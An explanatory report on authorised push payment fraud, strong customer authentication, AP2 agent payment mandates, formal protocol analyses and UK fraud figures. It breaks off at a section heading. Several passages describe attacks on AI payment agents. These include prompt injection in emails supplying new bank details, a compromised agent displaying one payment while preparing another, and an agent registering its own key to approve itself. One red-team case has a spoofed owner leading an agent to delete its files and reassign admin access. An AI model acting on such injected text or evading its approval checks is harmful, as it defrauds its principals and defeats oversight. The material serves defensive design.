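# Why authenticated instructions still fail when the person approving them is deceived

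## How a correctly authenticated payment can still be a fraud

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, so the victim gives the payment instruction and the bank carries it out exactly as given. Victims in the UK lost £576.4 million to it in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, which compiles the report from its members' figures. The other large class is unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment without the account holder's agreement. Passwords, one-time codes and fingerprint readers exist mainly to stop unauthorised fraud. They check that the person giving the instruction is the account holder, so an APP payment passes these checks because the victim is the account holder.

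Whether a fraud counts as authorised depends on who gives the payment instruction, and the lie can be much the same either way. UK Finance describes criminals who trick card customers into revealing a one-time passcode and then use it themselves, which counts as unauthorised fraud. If a criminal instead persuades the customer to make a bank transfer, it is authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

### Push payments, and why the money is hard to get back

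In a push payment, such as an ordinary bank transfer, the payer tells their own bank to send money to another account. A card purchase is a pull payment, because the shop's side asks for the money. Regulators use the term payment service provider (PSP) for a bank or any other firm that holds payment accounts or executes payments.

Most APP fraud in the UK goes through Faster Payments, a system that moves money between PSPs in close to real time. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, the money typically goes to a mule account, whose holder receives and passes on criminal funds. It may then go to a second mule who never dealt with the victim. The victim's bank cannot take money back directly from an account at another PSP, so it has to alert that firm, which can freeze only what is still there.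 UK Finance runs a platform on which firms share these alerts in real time, because speed improves the odds of a freeze. But the bank cannot send an alert until the victim realises they have been deceived, which sometimes takes years in investment and romance scams. Much therefore depends on what happens before the payer gives final approval.

### Four questions about one instruction

When people say that a payment "was approved", they may mean any of four things:

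- Who sent the instruction?
- Did anyone alter it on the way?
- Did the sender consent to this payment?
- Did that consent rest on true beliefs?

Authentication checks that an instruction comes from the holder of a given account, device or key. A system can separately check the instruction's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it, by comparing what the sender approved with what arrived.

Authorization is the act by which someone entitled to do so permits a specific payment or action, and consent is the agreement that the act expresses. Usually the two go together. They come apart when a person taps "approve" under a screen that shows the wrong payee: the tap is real, but the person never agreed to the payment that follows. (What the law counts as "authorised" is a further matter, on which statutes and courts have their own views.)

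A bank can check identity and integrity from data it holds, and it can infer consent from the approval. It can't check the payer's beliefs in the same way, because they concern facts outside the payment, such as who owns the account being paid, whether the goods exist, and whether the caller works for the bank. To know whether those beliefs are true, the bank would have to know what someone told the payer beforehand.

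### Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the detailed security rules for online payments in the EU. Its central requirement is strong customer authentication. The payer must present at least two elements from different categories: knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that a thief who breaks one is no closer to breaking the others. Together they produce an authentication code, which the payment service provider may accept only once and which nobody should be able to forge or work out from earlier codes.

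A code like that shows who is there, but not what they want to do. For remote electronic payments, the regulation therefore adds dynamic linking, which ties the code to one amount and one payee. The payment service provider must make the payer aware of both, generate a code specific to them, and accept only a code that corresponds to them. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid, so a code for £8,000 to one account can't be used to send £8,001 to that account or £8,000 to another. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, has the same article in almost the same words in its *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

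In practice, the authentication code is linked to an identifier for the payee, such as an account number. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has published a question about hardware tokens that accept only digits and so cannot compute a code over a full IBAN, the international bank account number, which contains letters. This problem arises only because the code must be linked to the account number. The code does not verify that the account belongs to the person the payer intends to pay.

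The rule does not prescribe how to compute the code, and the EBA has noted that the payer's own device need not compute it. One method is a digital signature. The signer's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short string of data from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes.

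Payment service providers may skip strong customer authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or running total, and for payments to anyone on a list of trusted beneficiaries the payer has created. The payer must authenticate strongly to add a name to the list, but later payments to that name can skip this step, so one mistaken approval can cover a series of payments.

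The British and EU rules are both about to change. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *UK modernising payment services regulation* that the British government found the standards reduced fraud but burdened customers, and that it has committed to revoking the provisions so that the FCA can write outcome-based rules. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Ue* that the EU Council formally adopted a new payments package on 29 October 2026, including a regulation that will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication.

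### The builder's £8,000

Suppose a small firm hires a builder to refit its workshop. The first instalment of £8,000 is due before work starts, and the firm's owner plans to pay it by bank transfer. This payment can go wrong in four ways.

- Case A: the owner approves £8,000 to the builder's account. Before the bank executes the payment, a criminal with access to the connection changes the account number.
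- Case B: the screen shows £8,000 and the builder's account. The data underneath name a fraudster's account, and the code covers those data.
- Case C: an email arrives to say that the builder has changed bank. The owner believes it, types in the new account number, sees it displayed correctly and approves.
- Case D: the account belongs to the builder, the very one the owner met and hired. The builder is a fraudster and never meant to do any work.

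| Case | Did the owner send it? | Unaltered since approval? | Consent to the payment made? | True beliefs? | Does dynamic linking help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No, about the payment data | Only with a protected display |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, about whose account it is | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, about the builder's intentions | No |

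Authentication alone lets all four through because the account owner is at the keyboard each time, using their own phone and fingerprint. It would have stopped a stranger who had only the owner's password.

Dynamic linking was designed to prevent the fraud in case A. The owner's code is valid only for the builder's account number, so a bank that follows the rule rejects the altered instruction, which has a different account number.

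In case B the code and the data agree, so a bank that compares the two finds nothing wrong. The regulation covers this problem separately by requiring PSPs to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees through every phase of the authentication. Where the payer uses a multi-purpose device such as a phone, PSPs must also run the sensitive software in separated secure environments and check that nobody has altered the software or the device. These duties are sensible, but a PSP meets them by securing the screen, and a stronger code would not help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of how AI agents obtain approval, makes the same point about passkeys, the signing keys that many phones now hold. The part of the phone that signs does not display what it signs, so the user sees whatever the page shows.

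In case C, the problem lies outside the computer. UK Finance classes such frauds as malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay a genuine party but is led to pay the fraudster's account. The category also includes impersonation, such as a fake police officer telling someone to move their savings to a "safe account". UK Finance gives criminals who pose as builders and claim to have new bank details as an example of invoice and mandate scams. These criminals often intercept emails or break into a mailbox, so the message about the new account may come from the builder's real address during a real conversation about the job.

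Dynamic linking protects the payee "agreed to by the payer", and the owner agreed to this account number, so the safeguard now protects the payment to the fraudster. If someone changed the payee back to the real builder's account after approval, the code would fail and the bank would refuse the payment. If the owner has saved the new account as a trusted beneficiary, the second instalment may not need strong authentication at all. A payee-name check is more likely to catch the fraud because it compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account, and the fraudster's email was false about whose account it was.

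In case D, even the name is right. The victim pays the party they meant to pay, but that party is a fraudster. UK Finance calls this a malicious payee. Purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams are all of this type. UK Finance thinks people who trust the payee are likely to go ahead despite any warnings, which is understandable because every detail they might check is correct.

Case D is also difficult because it can look exactly like bad luck. Frontier Economics distinguishes an APP scam from a civil dispute, which is a quarrel over the quality, delivery or terms of goods and services. If a builder takes £8,000 and then does poor work or turns up three months late, that is a civil dispute with the firm, but if the builder never intended to turn up, it is fraud. The two transfers may be identical in every field the bank can read on the day of the payment.

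People sometimes spot fraud that the payment data cannot show. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and returned to their branch in April 2025 because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van on suspicion of fraud. The customers had made the earlier payment by card through a chip-and-PIN machine, and nothing in UK Finance's description suggests that the card or PIN was not genuine. The warning signs were a cold call, a pushy manner and the lack of a contract.

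### When an AI agent makes the payment

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox, filling in a form or sending a payment, and carries them out through tools. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Such agents are already on sale to the public. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026, and on 2 December extended them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in the UK and the European Economic Area. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). American subscribers on the same plan also gained Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price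 cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

The usual safeguard is a pause for approval. The agent prepares a tool call, a structured request such as "pay this amount to this account", and the system holds it until an approver consents. The approver may be the principal, an employee or, increasingly, another piece of software. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at the time of action. Some payment schemes also record the approval as a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay.

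Agents can even misidentify who is speaking. Kodathala and colleagues describe a red-team exercise in which an outsider changed a chat display name to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent took the name and tone as proof of ownership, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. Requiring a valid signature from the owner's key would have prevented this.

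Suppose the firm's owner now gives the builder's invoice to an agent to pay. In case A, someone substitutes a different account after the owner taps "approve". The remedy is effect binding, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action approved. It extends dynamic linking from the amount and payee to every detail of the action. In case B, the agent itself may write the text on the approval screen, so a compromised agent can describe one payment and prepare another. A trusted display prevents this by using software that the agent cannot influence to generate the screen from the actual transaction data.

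Case C needs no compromised software. The agent reads the mailbox, finds the message about the new bank account, and puts the new number into the payment. The message may contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to change what the agent does, but a plausible lie about a bank account could be enough. The trusted display then correctly shows the fraudster's account number to an owner who may never have looked at the old one. Kodathala and colleagues state that their criterion for a sound approval is "necessary rather than sufficient", because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows accurately. In Case D, the plainest instance, the screen could show the owner everything about the payment and still contain nothing to object to.

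## Formal analysis: what a valid signature proves

A signature scheme is unforgeable if nobody who lacks the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message, however many signed messages they have already seen. So if a signature on "pay £8,000 to account X" is valid under the owner's public key, someone or something able to use the owner's secret key signed exactly that message. Concluding that the owner agreed to the payment requires several more assumptions, none of which follow from the mathematics of signatures.

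The first is key custody, which means that only the owner can make the key sign. If an agent on the owner's laptop can use the key without asking, a valid signature shows only that the agent ran. Custody can also fail when the key is first registered. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack in which the agent registers its own key for a user who has none, then approves its own requests.

The owner must also have seen what the key signed. Security engineers call this requirement "what you see is what you sign", and it fails when whoever controls the display gains from showing the owner something different. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where the signing interface showed the signers one transaction while they signed another.

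Finally, the approval must be fresh and work only once. A signature is data, so anyone who holds it can copy it, and the copy is as valid as the original. The usual remedy is to put a one-time number and an expiry time in the signed message and have the verifier record which numbers it has accepted. An expiry time alone is not enough. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) deals with replay in an early version of Google's agent payment protocol, whose mandates already had expiry times.

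If these assumptions hold, a valid signature shows that the owner saw "pay £8,000 to account X" and recently approved it once. This is real consent to the payment, but it doesn't show that account X belongs to the builder.

### Two worlds with the same record

In case C, the owner receives an email saying that the builder has changed banks. In the honest world this is true, and account X belongs to the builder. In the lying world a fraudster has broken into the builder's mailbox, and account X belongs to the fraudster. Suppose the email, the invoice and the approval screen are the same in both worlds, character for character.

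1. The owner decides on the basis of what they see, what people tell them and what they already believe. All of this is the same in both worlds, so the owner is equally likely to approve in each.
2. If the owner approves, the device signs the same message with the same key. Some schemes mix in a random number, but the device draws it in the same way in both worlds.
3. The signed records are therefore identical, apart from random numbers that have nothing to do with who owns the account.
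4. A verifier is a procedure that takes a record and accepts or rejects it. If all it sees is the record, it must treat both worlds alike. If it accepts 99% of payments from the honest world, it also accepts 99% of those from the lying world.

No step in this argument depends on the length of the key or the verifier's computing power, so stronger cryptography does not help. A valid signature also leaves the odds of fraud unchanged. Evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of how likely it is if the email is fraudulent to how likely it is if the email is honest. A valid signature is equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1. If one such email in 500 is fraudulent, then one in 500 of the signed payments that follow is fraudulent too.

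The signature still rules out the possibility that someone without the key sent the instruction, but it can't show whether the payee is lying.

The argument is exact only when the two worlds look the same to the signer. Real frauds often leave traces, such as an unusually large payment or a request at an odd hour, and a bank can look for them in the record. But the fraudster can control many of these traces, and one who reads the builder's mail can closely copy an honest request.

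In the nearest published example, Kodathala and colleagues showed automated approvers an agent's descriptions of pending actions. They deliberately gave one harmful action and one harmless action byte-identical descriptions, so no approver could distinguish the two using only the descriptions. A trusted display solves that problem because the underlying actions differ. In case C the underlying transactions are also identical, so the information needed to tell them apart has to come from outside the transaction.

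Several kinds of information could break the tie:

| Extra information | Does it help in case C? | Does it help in case D? |
|---|---|---|
| The name on account X | Yes, if the fraudster's account is in another name | No, the name is right |
| A call to the builder on a number the owner already had | Yes | No, the builder repeats the lie |
| Earlier payments into the account | Often, if the account is new or money leaves it at once | Sometimes |
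| Reports from other victims | Yes, if the fraudster has used the account before | Yes, unless the owner is the first victim |

Each fact differs between the two worlds and reaches the verifier by a route that the fraudster does not fully control. A signed statement from the payee fails this test because a dishonest builder can produce a valid signature on an invoice as easily as an honest builder can.

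### How AP2 records a purchase

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, standardisation will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Google designed the first version for pull payments such as cards and planned to add real-time bank transfers later.

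The protocol has five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, assembles the purchase and carries it out.
- The merchant supplies the checkout, meaning the final items and price, and fulfils the order.
- The credential provider gives access to the user's payment methods and releases a credential for this purchase only.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment and checks that the credential covers this checkout.
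- The trusted surface is the screen that shows the user what they are about to approve and obtains their consent.

The designers expect the shopping agent to be a language model, but the trusted surface must not rely on one. A single firm may play several of the five roles, or all of them. The checks then remain, but independent parties no longer carry them out.

AP2 has two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the user is buying. A payment mandate goes to the credential provider and the payment processor and covers the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase.

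The merchant signs the checkout, and both closed mandates carry a hash of that signed checkout, which ties them together. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can find a second document with the same hash. If someone steals a payment mandate for a £50 pair of shoes and attaches it to the checkout for a £500 phone, the hashes differ and the check fails.

When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

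1. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout.
2. The agent chooses a payment method and drafts both closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the contents, authenticates the user, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its own records and starts the payment.
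6. The payment processor checks that the token, the payment mandate and the checkout belong together. Both sides then issue signed receipts.

A user who will be absent during the purchase first approves open mandates, which contain the agent's public key and constraints such as a maximum price or a list of merchants. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones. The verifiers check that the agent's key is the one the user named and that the purchase meets every constraint. A merchant that is unsure can bring the user back to approve the final purchase directly. Otherwise, the user's signature covers only the constraints, and no human has seen the purchase.

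What a valid signature proves also depends on whose key signs for the user. In one of AP2's two models, the trusted surface signs with a credential that a third party has issued to the user. In the other, the firm that supplies the agent signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. A valid signature there proves that the supplier vouched for the consent. The supplier must prevent the agent from accessing the key, and a merchant has to trust each supplier separately.

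### What AP2's designers assume

AP2's documentation assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible", so it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. If a manipulated product listing deceives an agent, the constraints are supposed to keep the worst case "strictly bounded". The documentation covers five groups of threats (manipulated checkouts, manipulated payments, stolen payment credentials, manipulated product discovery and double spending) but does not list deception of the user as one.

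The defence against double spending relies partly on the shopping agent, which must not sign two overlapping purchases under one open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but the rules on double spending don't require them to. Because the agent can't be assumed trustworthy, ordinary code has to protect its signing key, which the documentation suggests as one way to implement the rule.

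AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, states that mandates and receipts that pass its dispute checks can serve as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". They show what the user saw only if the trusted surface displayed the contents faithfully. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, lists faithful display as a separate requirement, alongside key confidentiality and single use. It also requires verifiers to enforce the constraints in open mandates, but adds that this does not assume the constraints match what the user wanted.

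The earlier paper *Whispers of Wealth*, which tests prompt injection against the first version of AP2, also notes that the protocol enforces correct cryptography but does not guarantee that the information in a mandate is trustworthy. The merchant's signature on a checkout protects the price and description from later changes, even if the description is false because the goods do not exist.

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined AP2 and three other protocols with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The model's attacker can read, alter, block and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. Tamarin can prove that a property holds in every possible run or return a run in which it fails. In 86 cases, the researchers reproduced 46 known problems or calibration cases and found 40 new inconsistencies,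 many in how individually valid steps fit together. They trust a wallet only for the terms it explicitly authenticates.

Many properties checked in formal analysis require a matching authorization to occur before each effect. For example, if money moves to a merchant, the user must already have authorized that merchant and that amount. These properties cover only events in the protocol. If the merchant is a builder, the intention to do the work is not one of those events, so a proof can succeed whether or not the builder is honest.

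### Seven properties and what the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues set out seven properties that an approval of an agent's action should have. These properties apply to payments and to any other consequential action, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| P1, agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval | The agent replies "yes" in a chat it can write to |
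| P2, effect binding | The action that runs is exactly the one the user signed | The account number changes after approval |
| P3, freshness and single use | Each approval expires and works at most once | One approval releases two payments |
| P4, trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the screen from the action itself and labels any text from the agent | The screen leaves out a second recipient |
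| P5, non-repudiation | A third party with the public key can check what the user's device signed | The only record is an unsigned "approved" flag |
| P6, scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the user agreed to vary | The agent stretches permission for one payee to another |
| P7, flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by sheer number of requests | Twenty requests arrive at once |

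Agent Step-Up (ASU) is a reference system built to satisfy these properties. The agent sends a proposed action to a gateway on another machine. The gateway stores the action and shows it on the user's phone. The phone signs a challenge containing the action's hash, and the gateway runs the stored action. If the agent later submits different details, the gateway refuses them.

The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin with an unlimited number of sessions and an agent that is entirely under the attacker's control. They made three hypotheses explicit:

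- H1: the person decides from the trusted part of the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
- H2: only the person who holds the device can register the first key.
- H3: the page that asks for the signature shows the same action that the device signs.

The proof that each approval works at most once needs none of the three hypotheses. The proof that the user's device signed this exact action needs only H2. Proving in Tamarin that the *person* approved the action requires all three. The paper therefore defines P5 as a statement about the key, and assumes an honest page whenever it claims that the user saw the action.

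They also removed the hypotheses one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack each time. Without H1, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the person reads that description and approves. The claim about the signature still holds because the device did sign the payment of 500, but the claim about the person fails. Without H2, the agent registers the first key itself. Without H3, a dishonest page shows one action and has the phone sign another.

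The model does not represent the free text that a standing permission may leave open, and it replaces expiry times and one-time numbers with a fresh identifier for each approval. It also cannot establish that people read the screen. H1 assumes that they do, and how far this holds is an empirical question.

The threat model also excludes a person who "knowingly approves a harmful action that is displayed truthfully". It is unclear whether this covers the owner in case C, who knows which payment they are approving but not that it is harmful. The formal definition resolves this by counting a failure only when an action runs that the user did not approve. In case C, the screen truthfully shows the right account number, and the owner reads and approves it. H1, H2 and H3 all hold, and so does the theorem's conclusion that the owner approved the payment, so the fraud succeeds without contradicting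 the proof.

### How far limits cap the loss

Constraints avoid the problem of the two worlds because they don't depend on telling honest payees from dishonest ones. A £200 limit blocks a £300 payment in both worlds. The drawback is that it also blocks honest £300 payments.

Suppose a user signs an open payment mandate that lets an agent buy supplies repeatedly, with a maximum of £200 a purchase and £600 in total. If *c* is the limit per purchase, *n* the number of purchases allowed and *B* the total budget, then

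loss ≤ the smaller of *n* × *c* and *B*.

With no limit on the number of purchases, the agent can spend at most £600, for example in three purchases of £200. If the mandate allows only two purchases, the maximum falls to £400. Both limits hold even if every merchant is a fraudster and the agent obeys all of them, provided the verifiers enforce the constraints and the user does not sign anything else.

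Those conditions matter a great deal:

| What happens | Most that can be lost |
|---|---|
| The mandate allows repeated purchases, £200 each and £600 in total | £600 |
| Nobody keeps a running total, and the agent makes ten purchases | £2,000 |
| The user signs five such mandates | £3,000 |
| A fraudster persuades the user to set the limit at £8,000 | £8,000 |
| The user signs a mandate with no constraints | No cap from the mandate |

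A verifier that checks each purchase separately against a £600 budget will approve any number of £200 purchases. AP2's documentation requires the verifier to add up past spending. But when Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference code, they found that it enforces a cumulative budget only if the firm integrating the code stores past spending and supplies it to the check. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

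Programs can also disagree about units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum per purchase as a whole number of pence or cents, yet its example gives 100.50. If one program writes £200 as 20,000 pence and another reads that number as pounds, the limit becomes £20,000.

Each mandate has its own budget, so signing a second mandate adds a second budget. A deceived user may well sign another, because the fraudster can return with a new reason to pay. The roofers who came back for another £15,000 wanted a second approval of this kind. A cap that covers all of a user's mandates has to be set elsewhere, for instance on the bank account or card that funds them. It helps most if the user sets it before the fraudster appears and cannot raise it during a phone call.

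The constraints field is optional in AP2's general mandate format, and leaving it empty removes the cap. A verifier checks every constraint it finds and treats an unknown one as a failure, but if there are no constraints, no purchase can fail this check. The only remaining limit is whatever limit the card or account has.

### When a wallet signs more than the buyer approved

Unlike the signed limits discussed so far, those signed with a cryptocurrency wallet may not mean what they appear to mean. A wallet holds the keys to digital money and signs instructions for a token contract, the program on a blockchain that records the balances. The contract's code determines what a signed instruction does, which may be more than the buyer thinks.

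You et al. give the example of a buyer who agrees to pay a coffee merchant up to 25 dollars by Friday in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. The agent asks the wallet to sign a "permit" that names the merchant's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date. Every field matches what the buyer approved, but the permit gives the merchant a right to withdraw the money and send it to any address. Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit, and the right never expires. Anyone who steals the merchant's key a month later can take the 25 USDC, even though the merchant was honest when the buyer signed.

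The *authority closure* of a signed object is the set of all sequences of transfers that someone holding the object could cause. The object matches the buyer's mandate only if the mandate allows every one of those sequences. Checking only the intended payment is not enough, because the same object may also permit a payment that the mandate does not allow.

The paper's main theorem, "Name, cap, expire", gives three conditions that are necessary for a guarantee. The signed fields or known contract code must fix who can receive the money; otherwise, an attacker can name another account. The signed fields must also limit the total, or the attacker can keep withdrawing. Finally, every possible transfer must fall within the mandate's time window, or the attacker can simply wait. Together with a matching blockchain and token, these conditions are enough for a guarantee, assuming that the contracts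 work as their code specifies.

The total is the easiest condition for a display to obscure. A permission to spend 25 dollars a day for seven days allows 175 dollars, but a buyer who thought it covered a single purchase may notice only the 25.

The researchers generated 2,130 signed objects and ran them against contract code. Of these, 1,680 allowed at least one transfer outside the mandate. A check that combined the displayed fields, the expiry date and a list of approved addresses let 265 of the 1,680 through. The researchers' own checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these figures do not show how common such objects are in practice.

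The companion paper *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a card issuer can still check the merchant, amount and expiry date before money moves. A token contract checks only the fields that the wallet signed, so nobody is obliged to enforce a limit that the wallet left out. The paper treats manipulation of the agent before signing as a separate problem. Authority closure, too, takes the mandate as given. If a deceived buyer names a fraudster as the payee, the mandate allows a payment to the fraudster.

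### The four cases under signed mandates

Suppose the firm's owner has an agent pay the builder under AP2-style mandates, and that the protocol supports bank transfers.

Signatures work as intended in case A. The verifier rejects the altered payment because it no longer matches the signature. If the criminal copies the original approval unchanged, the second payment fails because each approval can be used only once.

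In case B, the screen shows the builder's account while the key signs a payment to the fraudster's. The signature is valid, and the two-worlds argument applies again because the record would be the same if the owner had knowingly approved the fraudster's account on an accurate screen. In a dispute, the signed record therefore counts against the owner, even though the owner is telling the truth. Only evidence from the device and its software could settle the matter. A trusted display prevents the fraud, but the mandate can't show afterwards whether the display was trustworthy.

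The outcome of Case C depends on when the owner set the limits. Suppose they signed an open mandate in January that allowed payments only to the builder's existing account, and the fraudulent email arrives in March. Even if the agent acts on the email, a payment to the new account violates the constraint and fails. The fraudster then has to persuade the owner to sign a new mandate. This extra step helps because the owner may remember to call the builder. But if the owner believes the email and signs, the new mandate is valid and every check passes.

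AP2's list of allowed payees contains merchant identifiers and names but no bank account numbers, so some other system has to translate the identifier into an account. A fraudster could deceive the firm that keeps those records, instead of the owner, by persuading it that the builder has changed banks. The owner's mandate would name the right builder, but the money would go to the wrong account.

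In case D the builder is the intended payee, the account is right, £8,000 is within the limit the owner chose, and the mandate has not expired. Smaller mandates can still reduce the loss. If the owner splits the £8,000 into four payments of £2,000 and signs each one only after inspecting the work for the one before, a builder who never turns up gets £2,000. Unlike the signed records, the inspection before the second payment distinguishes this builder from an honest one, who would have done some work by then. A more patient fraudster could complete the first stage and disappear after the second payment, but the owner would still lose only £2,000, because the first payment bought a quarter of the workshop.

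## Fraud statistics: losses through payments the customer authorised

Bank fraud figures don't divide exactly into the four ways of losing the builder's £8,000, but the British figures come close enough to show where most of the money goes. UK Finance has comparable data on authorised push payment (APP) fraud from 2020 onwards. The nearest unauthorised equivalent is remote banking fraud, in which the money also leaves by bank transfer, but the transfer is made by a criminal who has got into the victim's internet, telephone or mobile banking.

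| Losses, £ million | Unauthorised remote banking | All APP fraud | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 197.3 | 420.7 | 220.3 | 200.5 |
| 2021 | 199.5 | 583.2 | 284.2 | 298.8 |
| 2022 | 163.1 | 485.2 | 240.5 | 244.6 |
| 2023 | 151.7 | 459.7 | 198.1 | 261.5 |
| 2024 | 143.5 | 484.0 | 160.1 | 323.9 |
| 2025 | 104.4 | 576.4 | 139.3 | 437.2 |

The last two columns are sums of UK Finance's totals for individual scam types, so rounding leaves small gaps. (Anyone repeating the sum should avoid the personal losses for "impersonation: other" between 2020 and 2023, which are a copy of the refunds.)

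Between 2020 and 2025, losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 37%, while remote banking losses fell by 47%. The number of APP cases rose by 60%, from 154,614 to 248,070. The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). APP losses rose by 22% from the same months of 2025, to £316 million, while total unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million.

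### Did criminals switch from stealing credentials to deceiving their owners?

Many people in the industry think criminals are "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people", as Jonathan Frost of BioCatch puts it in UK Finance's press release on the 2025 figures. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks.

UK Finance publishes the value of remote banking fraud that banks prevented and the value that got through. The two add up to £591 million in 2020 and £345 million in 2025. Banks stopped about 67% of the total in 2020 and 70% in 2025, so better blocking explains only a small part of the fall in losses. Most of the fall came from criminals attempting less of this fraud, as one would expect if they had found something more profitable.

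The timing fits less well. Remote banking losses and APP losses moved in opposite directions only in 2024 and 2025. In 2021 APP losses rose by £163 million and remote banking losses rose slightly, and in 2022 and 2023 both fell. The big drop in attempted remote banking fraud came in 2022, when APP losses were also falling. The comparison also depends heavily on the starting year. Between 2021 and 2025, remote banking losses halved and APP losses fell slightly.

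At least part of the change has more ordinary explanations. Customers have been moving from browser-based banking to phone apps, and UK Finance expects fraud in a channel to fall as people use it less. Between 2020 and 2025, internet banking losses fell from £159.7 million to £52.6 million, while mobile banking losses rose from £21.6 million to £43.9 million. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for some of the rise in APP losses. Victims may also be more likely to report losses, including small ones, now that banks must refund many of them.

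Credential theft is also still common. Criminals used stolen card details for remote purchases in 3.2 million cases in 2025, about a third more than in 2020, although losses fell from £452.6 million to £423.5 million. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of the fraud-prevention body Cifas filed over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for those months, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the rise.

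Theft and deception are also hard to separate in these data. Card fraud counts as unauthorised even when the criminal tricked the customer into revealing a one-time passcode, so the APP figure leaves out an unknown amount of fraud that relied on deceiving the account holder.

Since 2023, losses from payments that victims made themselves have grown quickly, while losses from break-ins to bank accounts have shrunk. We cannot tell from these totals whether the same criminals changed their methods.

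### What victims thought they were paying for

UK Finance divides APP fraud into eight types. The first four in the table are malicious payee scams and the rest are malicious redirection.

| Scam type | What the victim believes | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2025 | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The seller will deliver the goods or service | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 |
| Investment | The investment exists and will pay well | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 |
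| Romance | A partner they met online needs money | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 |
| Advance fee | A fee or deposit will release something worth more | 24,080 | £58.4m | £2,400 |
| Invoice and mandate | A genuine supplier has new bank details | 2,305 | £41.3m | £17,900 |
| CEO | The boss wants an urgent payment | 197 | £5.6m | £28,400 |
| Impersonation: police or bank | Their money is at risk and has to move | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 |
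| Impersonation: other | They owe a fine, a tax bill or a refund | 18,435 | £36.9m | £2,000 |

Purchase scams made up 71% of cases but only a fifth of losses, while investment scams made up 6% of cases and 38% of losses. A safeguard could therefore stop most frauds but save relatively little money, or stop few frauds and prevent a large share of the losses.

Victims often approve more than one payment. The average APP case involved 2.1 payments in 2025, up from 1.6 in 2020. The average was 3.8 for investment scams and 9.7 for romance scams, so requiring a fresh signature for each payment would have produced nearly ten valid signatures per romance scam. A limit on each payment doesn't help much either, since the average payment in a romance scam was about £640. UK Finance notes that malicious payee scams often begin with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the larger ones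 that follow harder to detect.

### More of the money now goes where the victim meant to send it

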